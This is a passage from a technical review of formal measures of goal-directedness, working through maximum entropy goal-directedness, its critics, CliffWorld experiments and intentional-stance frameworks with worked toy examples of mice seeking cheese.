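Orseau and colleagues compared the agent description with a large class of devices, whereas MEG compares it only with a uniform guess. A mouse that plans its route and a mouse with a hard-wired rule to turn towards the smell of cheese therefore get the same score if they make the same moves with the same probabilities. This fits Dennett's view, but it is less helpful to an observer who wants to know whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a simple habit does.

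The result depends heavily on which alternative the goal-directed explanation is compared with. Kenton and colleagues' mouse, for example, always goes right without seeing the cheese. The Bayesian comparison of agent and device is a tie, but MEG gives the mouse the maximum score of 0.69, because going right is the only optimal action and a coin flip predicts it badly. If the observer wrongly assumes that the mouse can see the cheese, the score falls to 0.37, because the mouse then seems to make a mistake on the one run in ten when the cheese is on the left. The rock that blocks a pipe also gets the maximum score if the observer lists "shift" as a possible action, but it scores 0 if staying put is the only action listed.

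Replacing MEG's uniform guess with the best possible rule would overcorrect. That rule would give the correct probability of every action in every situation, so it would predict at least as well as any goal can, and no system would ever score above 0. The devices of Orseau and colleagues avoided this problem because they had to learn their rules from the record. A useful baseline must predict better than chance but be penalised for its complexity, and MEG doesn't include one.

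Even a uniform guess depends on how the observer lists the actions. For example, if the mouse can move slowly or quickly, the observer may list these as two actions or as one.

| Actions the observer lists | Mouse that heads for the cheese 50% of the time | 80% mouse | Perfect mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards; away | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| towards; away slowly; away quickly | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
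| towards slowly; towards quickly; away | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

In the last row, a uniform guess gives the mouse a two-thirds chance of heading for the cheese. The 80% mouse is slightly above that rate, but the 50% mouse is further below it and so gets the higher unsigned score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may depend on whether the decision variable has two values or many. The table shows that this dependence can reverse the ranking of two systems.

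### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then optimal, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese, and that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

The objection works against the informal definition, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal predicts its behaviour well. The cheese hypothesis predicts random movement, and a random mouse does move randomly. But the formula subtracts the score of a uniform guess, which leaves 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But 0 is the bottom of the scale,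 where the goal predicts behaviour no better than a uniform guess. The objection still shows that a mouse searching hard for cheese also scores 0, though putting some cheese in the grid would provide evidence of its goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of result, since they say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

The second case is the inescapable black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the theorem about influence applies depends on whether one says that the mouse's choice "affects" the outcome. The theorem, as stated, does depend on how the observer draws the graph, because it requires that no path lead from the decision to the utility. But if every move leads to the same utility, all policies have the same average utility, so the MEG score is 0 whether or not the graph has such a path.

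The observer's description affects the score only if it changes the utility function. Suppose the black hole is closer on the left, and the observer proposes that the mouse wants to be swallowed as soon as possible. Going left is then the unique best action, and a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. This score should differ from the score for wanting to be swallowed eventually, because the goals are different.

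The third case has two mice and one piece of cheese. The mice decide simultaneously, and each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Rajcic and Søgaard draw this as a graph with a loop between the two decisions. They conclude that the joint probabilities no longer factorise and that the problem is computationally intractable.

The loop comes from an inconsistent description, and none of the following versions needs one. If the mice decide at the same moment, neither can see the other's decision before making its own. If one moves first, only the second can react. If they react to each other over time, each move depends on earlier moves.

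Decision rules can depend on each other in a loop even when the graph of the variables has no loop. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university and an algorithm that then decides whether to hire the worker. The graph of the variables has no loop because the degree comes before the job offer. But the best rule for each side depends on the rule the other follows, so a second graph, showing which decision rules matter to which others, has a loop. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, draw the same distinction between the ordinary graph, which never has loops, and the arrows between mechanisms, which may form them.

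The second kind of loop makes it hard to work out what two rational mice would do. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the work can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG doesn't require that calculation, because the observer is scoring a policy that a mouse already has. Hammond and colleagues show that once an observer fixes one player's policy, that player's decision becomes an ordinary chance variable, so the second mouse becomes part of the first mouse's environment.

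Suppose mouse A gets +1 if it reaches the cheese alone, −1 if both mice go there and fight, and 0 if it stays away. Neither sees the other's move, and A heads for the cheese 80% of the time. If mouse B goes there 20% of the time, heading for the cheese is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 to A, and A's MEG is 0.19. If B goes there half the time, both of A's actions are worth 0, and A scores 0. If B goes there 80% of the time, heading for the cheese is worth −0.6, and A scores 0.19 again, or −0.19 on the signed version. A behaves the same way in all three cases, so its score for this utility function depends on B's policy as well as its own.

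A is harder to score if B learns. To compute A's score in a longer task, the observer has to run other policies in A's place, and B may change its behaviour in response. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies are frozen but fails when everyone is learning at once. The observer must therefore either freeze B, which gives A's score against B's current policy, or replace the one-agent behaviour model. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a possible replacement, in which the agents take turns making softmax responses to one another until their joint behaviour settles into a stable distribution. This joint model gives predictions for two mice that keep adjusting to each other.

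## Scoring behaviour when the utility function is unknown

An observer may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues use this example to motivate a version of MEG for unknown goals. The observer states a class $\mathcal U$ of candidate utility functions, and the score is the highest that any member achieves:

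$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{U\in\mathcal U}\ \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

Alternatively, the observer can just name one or more *target variables* that the system's utility might depend on. The class then contains every function that assigns a number to each combination of their values. For the recommender, the target might be the users' preferences a month later.

For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, suppose the target is whether it gets the cheese. The units of utility don't matter, so only three utility functions need considering. Getting the cheese has higher utility in the first, lower utility in the second, and the same utility as not getting it in the third. The first two score 0.19 and the third scores 0, so the mouse's score for this target is 0.19.

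The score is 0 unless the system can affect at least one target variable. It may only observe the others, which matters for systems that follow instructions. Suppose someone randomly tells a robot to fetch a red or a blue ball, and it always obeys. If the target is only the colour of the ball it brings, the robot scores 0, because it brings each colour half the time and assuming it prefers one doesn't help predict which it will bring. If the target also includes the instruction, the robot scores the maximum of 0.69.

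### Searching the class

When the utility function is known, the algorithm only has to find the best value of the rationality parameter β. When it is unknown, the algorithm also has to find the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues represent the class by a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network. They adjust θ and β together, and recompute the model's policy after each step. The direction of the adjustment to θ is

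$$\mathbb E_\pi[\nabla_\theta U]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[\nabla_\theta U],$$

where $\nabla_\theta U$ is the change in utility for a small change in each parameter. (Strictly, the slope of the score is β times this, which makes no difference to the direction while β is positive.) If the parameters are simply a list of rewards, one per outcome, the rule is easy to follow. The algorithm raises the reward of outcomes that the system reaches more often than the model does, and lowers the reward of those it reaches less often.

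For the 80% mouse, both rewards start at 0 and β stays at 1. The mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time and the model gets it 50% of the time, so with a step size of 1, the first update moves the reward for cheese to 0.3 and the reward for no cheese to −0.3. The model now gets the cheese 65% of the time, and the next update is half as large. The updates shrink towards zero as the model approaches 80%.

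With a neural network, the search can stop at a utility function that no small change improves, even though a very different one would score higher. The function it finds still belongs to the class, so its score is a lower bound on the class's true score. A low score may mean that no utility function in the class predicts the behaviour, or only that the search failed to find one that does.

This guarantee applies when the observer has the system's actual policy. If the observer has only a record of behaviour, a large class can also fit more of the chance patterns in the record, which raises the score. Suppose the mouse moves at random and the observer records ten runs, five with the cheese on each side. The average estimate rises from about 0.05 to about 0.12 if the class allows a separate preference for each side. So a score that a neural network finds from a short record may be too low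 or too high.

### Why the highest score can't choose the target

Adding a variable to the target set never lowers the score, so an observer who doesn't know what a system cares about can't find out by trying several sets of target variables and keeping the one with the highest score. Every utility function of the old variables is also a utility function of the larger set that ignores the new variable, so the maximum is taken over all the old functions and more.

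MEG cannot exceed the score of a perfect forecast, because no prediction of a policy can do better on average than the policy's own probabilities. For a single decision, this maximum is log |dom(D)| minus the policy's entropy. MEG always reaches the maximum when the target set contains all of the system's observations and actions. The observer can then set the utility of each action in each situation to the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it, and a softmax with β = 1 reproduces the policy exactly. With these targets, MEG measures only how predictable the system is.

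For a deterministic policy the entropy is 0, so the ceiling is the maximum possible score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, given a rich enough class of utility functions. They conclude that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. To be rich enough, the class must include utility functions that depend on both the situation and the action. For example, a perfect cheese-seeking mouse goes left half the time and right half the time, so a utility function of direction alone gives it a score of 0.

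They avoid the problem by choosing target variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the states of a gridworld, and mention penalties on complicated utility functions as an alternative. Excluding the actions doesn't always help, because other variables may reveal them. For example, the mouse discussed earlier always succeeds when the cheese is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. If we add its final position as a second target, then where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese together reveal where the cheese was and which way the mouse went. A utility function of these two outcomes can therefore fit the two situations separately, with a very strong preference for cheese on the left over an empty square on the right, and a weak preference for cheese on the right over an empty square on the left. The score rises from 0.19 to almost 0.36, the ceiling for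 this mouse, because its mistakes on the right now count as part of its goal.

The same issue will come up if researchers use a system's internal states. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to neural networks by letting the utility function depend on a network's hidden states. Those states normally carry information about what the network has just seen and is about to do, so an unrestricted function of them could give almost any network a score close to the maximum.

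### When a means scores at least as high as the end

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about outcomes that lie between a system's decisions and some later outcome. Let D be the decisions, T the later outcome and M the variables in between. Suppose that M *screens off* T from D, which means that once M is known, the decisions provide no further information about T. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_M(D).$$

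The system looks at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. They call such means *pseudo-terminal goals*.

The proof converts any utility function of T into one of M by averaging:

$$U_M(m)=\sum_t P(T=t\mid M=m)\,U_T(t).$$

Because of the screening-off condition, the probabilities in this formula are the same whatever policy the system follows. Every policy therefore has the same average utility under $U_M$ as under $U_T$, and the most random policy at each level is the same too. All the predictions available with T as the target are also available with M, so the best prediction with M is at least as good. (The paper's proof prints the last inclusion the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

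In a simple version of Kenton and colleagues' mouse example, the mouse chooses a side of the ice without seeing the cheese. Its choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, a utility of 1 for cheese gives an expected utility of 0.9 for being on the right and 0.1 for being on the left. A mouse that always chooses right then scores 0.69 for both cheese and position, so the scores don't distinguish between the two targets. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, both positions have an expected utility of 0.5. The same mouse then scores 0 for cheese but still 0.69 for position.

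The screening-off condition fails if the mouse can see the cheese. The cheese's location then affects both the mouse's choice and whether it gets the cheese, so the two remain correlated even when the mouse's position is known. A perfect cheese-seeker scores 0.69 for cheese and 0 for position, because it wants to be on the left in some runs and on the right in others. A means counts as a pseudo-terminal goal only if the system prefers the same value of it in all circumstances.

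Because of the theorem, an observer does not need to follow a system's effects indefinitely. MacDermott and colleagues write that an agent with goals for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This holds for decisions made before tomorrow, provided the description of tomorrow includes everything through which those decisions affect next week. The drawback is that, in a search for the highest-scoring target, the distant outcome will never score higher than a complete description of the steps that lead to it, even if the system was built to achieve that outcome.

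### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility score, they used the class of utility functions that depend only on the agent's square and that a neural network with 256 hidden units can represent.

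One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region along the top row and down the last column, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility score | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score falls by half when the goal is larger, because more policies do well and doing well is therefore weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. The unknown-utility score barely changes because, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, the optimal policy for a large goal region still goes to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's movements better than the true reward does, since the true reward gives the agent no reason, once there, to prefer them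 to other goal squares. Maximising over a class of utility functions therefore favours the narrowest goal that fits the behaviour. An observer who took the highest-scoring utility function to be the agent's goal would conclude that the agent wants particular squares, although its policy was optimal for a reward that treats all goal squares alike.

The known-utility score rises slightly from 3 squares to 4, which the paper doesn't explain. The calculation has no random element, so the rise can't be random variation. The larger region may change the best route. An optimal policy scores lower on a decision when several moves are equally good, and the new route may have fewer such ties. Or the algorithm, which approaches the true score of an optimal policy without reaching it, may have stopped closer to it in one case than in the other.

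The first row shows that the search gives only a lower bound on the best score in the class. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent almost any assignment of rewards to 40 squares, including the true one, so the best score should be at least about 37.8, but the search averaged 34.3. This shortfall of 3.5 nats is as large as the whole range of the unknown-utility column, so the small differences between its rows may be due more to the search than to the agent.

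The other experiment used ε-greedy policies with different error rates.

| ε | Known-utility score | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy becomes more random, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. But when only one move in ten is an error, the known-utility score falls by 94%, from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4, while the unknown-utility score falls by about a quarter. Randomness alone can't account for the larger drop. With four moves, one of them best, this error rate lowers the maximum possible score by between a quarter and a third, depending on whether an erring agent can pick the best move by chance.

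The likely cause is a mismatch between the softmax and ε-greedy behaviour models, since an ε-greedy agent steps off a cliff as readily as it takes a small detour. Suppose an agent takes the best of four moves 90% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. If the three errors lose equal utility, a softmax can match these probabilities exactly and the score is 0.95, compared with 1.39 for a perfect agent. If two of the errors lose 1 unit of utility and the third loses 20, any β high enough to predict the good moves gives the worst error almost no probability. The best compromise is a β of about 0.2, and the score drops to 0.26.

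When the utility function is free to vary, the search can find one that makes the errors closer to equally bad, perhaps by making the cliff no worse than other wrong squares. That would explain why the unknown-utility score is more than ten times as high at ε = 0.1. It would also mean that the best-scoring utility function leaves out the agent's most obvious reason for taking care. With the true reward, these policies fit the ε-greedy behaviour model of Orseau and colleagues by construction, so the score of 2.4 reflects the choice of behaviour model as much as the agent.

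### How finely to describe the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures of goal-directedness can't determine how specific a goal is. A tennis player may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it within a certain time. A mouse may want cheese, mozzarella, or one brand of mozzarella. More generally, they ask how an observer could distinguish a goal with several conditions from one with the same conditions plus another. They consider this very hard without precise definitions of the goals, which they think would be impractical outside toy examples.

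MEG can distinguish some of these goals if the test gives the system a choice between them. For example, the test could let a mouse choose among four open boxes, one with cheddar, one with brie and two empty.

| Behaviour | Score for "any cheese" | Score for "cheddar" | Highest score over all utilities of the box's contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Takes cheddar and brie equally often | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

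For the second mouse, the more specific goal does worse, and the best utility function gives both cheeses the same value. So an observer who uses a detailed target variable doesn't have to attribute a detailed goal.

The first mouse's utility function is harder to identify, because the mouse may care only about cheddar or may like both cheeses and prefer cheddar. The observer can find out which by emptying the cheddar box in half of the trials. If the mouse then always takes the brie, "cheddar" scores an average of 0.69 over all the trials and "any cheese" scores 1.04. A utility function that ranks cheddar first, brie second and an empty box last scores 1.39. But if the observer has only cheddar, "cheddar" and "any cheese" make the same predictions and get the same score.

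Rajcic and Søgaard are right about the choice of target variable. The warning by MacDermott and colleagues about whether a variable has two values or many applies to outcomes as well as decisions. When the utility function is unknown, a finer outcome variable, such as which kind of cheese the mouse gets, scores at least as high as a coarser one, such as whether it gets cheese. This is because the coarse variable summarises the finer one, so any utility function of the coarse variable is also one of the finer variable. The score therefore never gives a reason to prefer the coarser description, but the observer can still learn from the difference between the two scores. The difference is 0.69 for the mouse that always takes the cheddar and 0 for the other mouse, which means that the kind of cheese adds nothing to the prediction of the other mouse's behaviour. MEG has no threshold for how large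 the difference must be before the extra detail is worth including.

A system's score may also be misleadingly low if the system cares about something the observer didn't measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

### Dependence on the situations a system visits

MEG averages over the situations that the system's own policy leads to. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores if their first moves lead to different places. Suppose a mouse enters one of two rooms, each offering ten trials with a piece of cheese on a random side. The mouse would always get the cheese in the left room and would move at random in the right room. If it enters the left room, it scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 for cheese. A second mouse that would behave the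 same way in both rooms, but enters the right one, scores 0.

Even a perfect score for the right goal may not predict what a system will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise the chance of a good outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and is at a certain level in 40% of patients. The AI has correctly learned that treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so it prefers treatment 1. If it always chooses treatment 1, it gets the maximum MEG for good outcomes, 0.69.

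Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the existing data exactly but make different predictions for these patients. In one, treatment 0 succeeds for 20% of them and treatment 1 for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI might have learned either model. Its goal and past behaviour are the same in both cases, but it will choose treatment 1 if it learned the first model and treatment 0 if it learned the second.

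Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in a changed environment. They assume that the AI knows the effects of its decisions in the original environment and always chooses what it believes is best. The result depends heavily on how common the new condition already was. Among the patients who had that blood pressure anyway, treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time. Let q be the share of such patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for everyone else under the new drug and treatment 0 succeeds for all of them. The advantage of treatment 1 is then q − (½q + 1 − q) = 1.5q − 1. At q = 0.4 this is −0.4, so the observer can't exclude treatment 0. The observer could exclude it if q were above two thirds and the success rates stayed the same.

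MacDermott and colleagues suggest scoring systems under interventions because they expect a system's true goals to keep predicting its behaviour when conditions change, and spurious goals to predict it only as long as they coincide with the true ones. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that gets cheese by looking for something yellow. The goals "yellow" and "cheese" have the same score until someone offers the mouse white cheese or a yellow block of wood.

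Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out an intervention of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, though they didn't compute MEG. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid in which a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model collected the key in every run, as it would have done whether it was pursuing the key for its own sake or only to reach the goal. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but took the key in only 17%, so the key had mostly been a means to the goal. The key still had some influence, since 75% of the model's suboptimal moves without the door were towards it.

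An observer who wants a single score across interventions has to decide how often each one occurs. Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and always goes to it, and the observer scores two possible goals, reaching the cheese and being on the right. If the cheese is always on the right, both goals score 0.69. If the observer moves the cheese to the left in one run out of ten, the score for being on the right falls to 0.37. If the observer moves it in half of the runs, that score falls to 0. The score for reaching the cheese stays at 0.69 in all three cases.

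Amin and Singh show that a few well-chosen environments can identify a reward, which offers some guidance on which interventions to use. However, Arghal and colleagues point out that this assumes an agent that behaves optimally and generalises perfectly to every new environment, which they think is unlikely for agents built from language models. If a model does not respond when a goal is moved, it may not be pursuing that goal, or it may have failed to register the move.

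## Listing every consistent attribution of beliefs and goals

An observer can also ask which beliefs and goals a system could have without contradiction, regardless of how well they predict its behaviour. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor and others have developed this approach since 2021. They agree with Dennett that treating something as an agent is optional, but whether a particular interpretation fits a particular system is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

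### Reading internal states as beliefs

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a machine that has internal states and receives inputs but doesn't act. An *interpretation map* assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over hidden conditions of the outside world, which the observer reads as the machine's beliefs in that state. The observer also supplies a model that gives the probability of each input under each hidden condition.

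The interpretation is consistent if the assigned beliefs always change as Bayes' rule requires. When the hidden condition never changes, this means that

$$\psi(h\mid y)\,P(s\mid h)=P(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y')$$

whenever the machine can move from state y to state y′ on receiving input s. Here ψ(h | y) is the probability that the map assigns to condition h in state y, and P(s | y) is the probability of the input according to those beliefs.

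The paper's smallest example has three states and two inputs. It could be the memory of a toy mouse with a cheese detector:

| Current state | Detector signals "left" | Detector signals "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | moves to L | moves to R |
| L | stays in L | jumps at random |
| R | jumps at random | stays in R |

Suppose that in the observer's model the cheese never changes sides and the detector never errs. The map assigns Blank even odds, L certainty of "left" and R certainty of "right". When a "left" signal arrives in Blank, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "left" from ½ to 1, and the machine moves to L, as it should. In L, a "right" signal has probability 0 under the assigned beliefs. Both sides of the equation are 0, so it holds whatever the machine does next. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible*.

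The map could also assign Blank a 90% belief in "left", because a single signal would still lead to certainty. The machine's dynamics fit both starting beliefs equally well.

The model can vary too. Suppose the toy mouse doesn't jump at random but always moves to the state that matches the latest signal. The observer can then assume that the cheese sometimes moves and that each signal reveals its new position. This model is consistent no matter how often the observer assumes the cheese moves. The original model also remains consistent, although the mouse now keeps receiving signals that it supposedly considers impossible. But the test would rule out the moving-cheese model if the mouse sometimes stayed in L after a "right" signal, since that model requires the mouse to be certain of "right" at that point.

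The real environment doesn't affect which attributions are consistent. Even if an experimenter moves the cheese every minute, we can still interpret the mouse as believing that cheese never moves, because a consistent belief can be false.

Consistent interpretations of the same machine can attribute different predictions about the next input to it. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts two kinds of signal separately, say "right" and "left". An observer can read it as estimating how often "right" occurs, with every frequency equally likely at first. The observer can also read it as deciding between two possibilities, that "right" occurs 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Then only k, the "right" count minus the "left" count, matters, and the probability of the first possibility is $3^k/(1+3^k)$. (The formula printed in the paper must be a misprint, because its two probabilities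 add to ½.) After ten "right" signals and eight "left" ones, the machine expects another "right" with probability 0.55 on the first reading and 0.70 on the second.

The test is also brittle because it considers only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. Virgo and colleagues show that if every state can follow every other on every input, a consistent map must assign the same beliefs to all states. If a memory fault put the toy mouse into an arbitrary state once in a billion steps, it would therefore rule out every interpretation on which the mouse learns anything, though the mouse's behaviour would look the same. A score based on prediction would hardly change. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate Bayesian updating, but they don't give any.

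### Adding a decision problem

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goal. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* adds one using a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. A POMDP specifies the hidden states, the actions, how actions change the hidden state, what the agent observes, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. A machine counts as solving the POMDP if its assigned beliefs update by Bayes' rule, given its own actions, and its output in every internal state is the best action for the beliefs assigned to that state. The machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

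Suppose the toy mouse goes left in Blank and L, and right in R. With the stationary-cheese model and a reward for reaching the cheese, it passes if the belief assigned to Blank puts at least ½ on "left". It also passes if the observer supposes that the detector always points away from the cheese and that the mouse wants to avoid cheese. In state L, the mouse is certain that the cheese is on the right, so it goes left to get away. Reversing the beliefs and the goal together leaves the behaviour the same. The mouse also passes with an all-zero reward, since every action is then optimal.

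Reversing only the goal doesn't give a consistent attribution, because a mouse that wants to avoid cheese and knows where the cheese is would not walk towards it. The unsigned version of MEG, by contrast, gives a goal and its opposite the same score.

Biehl and Virgo prove that non-trivial cases exist by building a machine from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number m, which represents, under the map, the probability that a hidden variable is in the first of two conditions. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. In the table of rewards, action 1 earns 4 in the first condition and −4 in the second, and action 2 earns 0 and −3. These numbers can't be rewards, because a machine certain of the first condition would do better by taking action 1 from then on, however much it discounted the future, but this machine takes action 2. Its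 choices make sense if the numbers are costs to be minimised, and Sondik's title refers to "discounted costs". With the signs reversed, the example illustrates the definition.

### One object for both belief and desire

McGregor and colleagues leave out the internal states and assume that a theorist knows the system's policy completely, including how it would respond to sequences of inputs that never occur. The theorist then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends it inputs, and on some steps registers a success that the system can't observe. The theorist may attribute that environment to the system if no other policy would have a higher chance of at least one success in it.

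The imagined environment represents both what the system believes about the world and what it is trying to achieve. McGregor and colleagues call it a *normative-epistemic state*, and its two parts are hard to separate. Inverse reinforcement learning usually fixes the environment and infers the reward, whereas here both can vary, so even more attributions fit.

They also ask what the theorist may attribute one step later, after the system has acted and received an input. The answer differs slightly from the old beliefs updated by Bayes' rule on that action and input, as one of their examples shows. On the first step, the system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters situation X. Otherwise it enters situation Y without having succeeded. Action A brings success in X, action B brings success in Y, and the system can't tell X from Y.

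Ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, which favours A. But a system in X has already succeeded, and further successes add nothing. If the wrong action brings no success on that step, B gives an overall chance of success of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and A gives 0.9. The best policy is therefore to act as if the system were certainly in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that an attribution always remains permissible if the theorist updates it on the action, the input and the assumption that no success has occurred yet, even if one has. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

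The theorist can avoid the odd update by rewriting the goal. If the imagined environment allows at most one success, nothing the system does in X matters any more, and ordinary Bayesian updating gives the right answer. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour. The odd update comes from counting only the first success. A system that wanted as many successes as possible would choose A, and its beliefs would update in the ordinary way.

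### Every deterministic system passes

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some imagined environment. In that environment, the system has a ¾ chance of success on each step as long as it has always followed its policy exactly. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. A system that keeps to the policy is therefore sure to succeed eventually, while any other policy might fail. This is similar to the twitching creature's utility function, except that the beliefs are contrived as well as the goal.

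The theorem rules out a test that relies on optimality alone. It also leads McGregor and colleagues to question whether a Bayesian comparison like that of Orseau and colleagues can separate agents from other systems even in principle. That doubt is too pessimistic if the observer restricts or weights the candidate goals, as Orseau and colleagues do.

A policy that makes random choices can be optimal but never uniquely so, because its success rate is an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which does as well. If the mouse that heads for visible cheese 80% of the time has only one chance, it can be optimal only for goals on which both directions are equally good, so wanting the cheese isn't among the permissible attributions. MEG gives the same mouse a score of 0.19.

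### Making room for limited minds

The framework can cover some imperfect systems if the theorist compares them only with others that have the same limitations. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all exits look alike and the driver has no memory. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, although it succeeds a quarter of the time.

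However, the attribution fails once the driver has passed the first exit. Leaving at the next exit is then certain to succeed, but the driver still tosses a coin. Value-laden filtering would attribute a belief that makes the driver's behaviour irrational.

McGregor and colleagues prove that filtering works whenever the comparison class is *closed under trajectory splicing*. If two policies in such a class could both produce a certain history, the class also contains a policy that follows the first until that history occurs and then continues like the second. Limits on memory generally break this condition, but a minimum probability for every action satisfies it. Filtering can therefore handle the 80% mouse, which is the best possible cheese-seeker among policies that choose each direction at least 20% of the time.

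A mouse that finds the cheese on 60% of runs counts as optimal if the theorist sets the minimum possible error rate at 40%, and one that finds it on 51% of runs counts as optimal if the minimum is 49%. Without independent evidence about the system's limits, the theorist can count any system with a steady error rate below one half as perfectly rational.

### What the observer supplies and gets back

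All three versions require the observer to specify the system and which signals are its inputs and outputs. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tried to derive the system from the dynamics of a simulated world. His criterion picks out patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. He acknowledges that soap bubbles also meet this criterion, so it identifies candidates for agents rather than agents.

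The 2021 and 2022 versions also need the system's internal dynamics, an interpretation map and a model of the hidden world, and the 2022 version adds the rewards. The input-output version needs the complete policy, an imagined environment and, for limited systems, a comparison class. None of them needs a prior or a rival explanation, because they don't weigh explanations against each other. Each version produces a set of attributions that pass its consistency test.

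In the input-output version, watching the system for longer can't shrink the set of permissible attributions, because the theorist already knows how the system would respond to every input. These attributions all predict the same behaviour but can explain it differently, so they can also differ on what someone would have to change to alter it. For example, someone could turn the toy mouse around by changing its goal if it wants cheese and trusts its detector, or by correcting its belief about the detector if it wants to avoid cheese and thinks the detector points the wrong way.

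Virgo and colleagues suggest that evidence from outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for, might favour one interpretation. McGregor and colleagues consider the lack of any ranking a crucial gap, since Dennett held that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality. They also point out that their attributions leave out the form a belief takes. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework can't distinguish these beliefs, which matters for explaining delays and mistakes.

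### Weighting the goals instead

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, keeps every candidate goal and gives each a probability. Preference utilitarianism recommends satisfying everyone's preferences as far as possible, and he wanted to define those preferences in a world that contains only physics. He models this world as a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule updates a collection of cells at every step. Any finite pattern of cells is a candidate for having preferences, so the observer doesn't have to draw the system's boundary first.

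For a pattern x and a utility function u, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(u\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(x)}.$$

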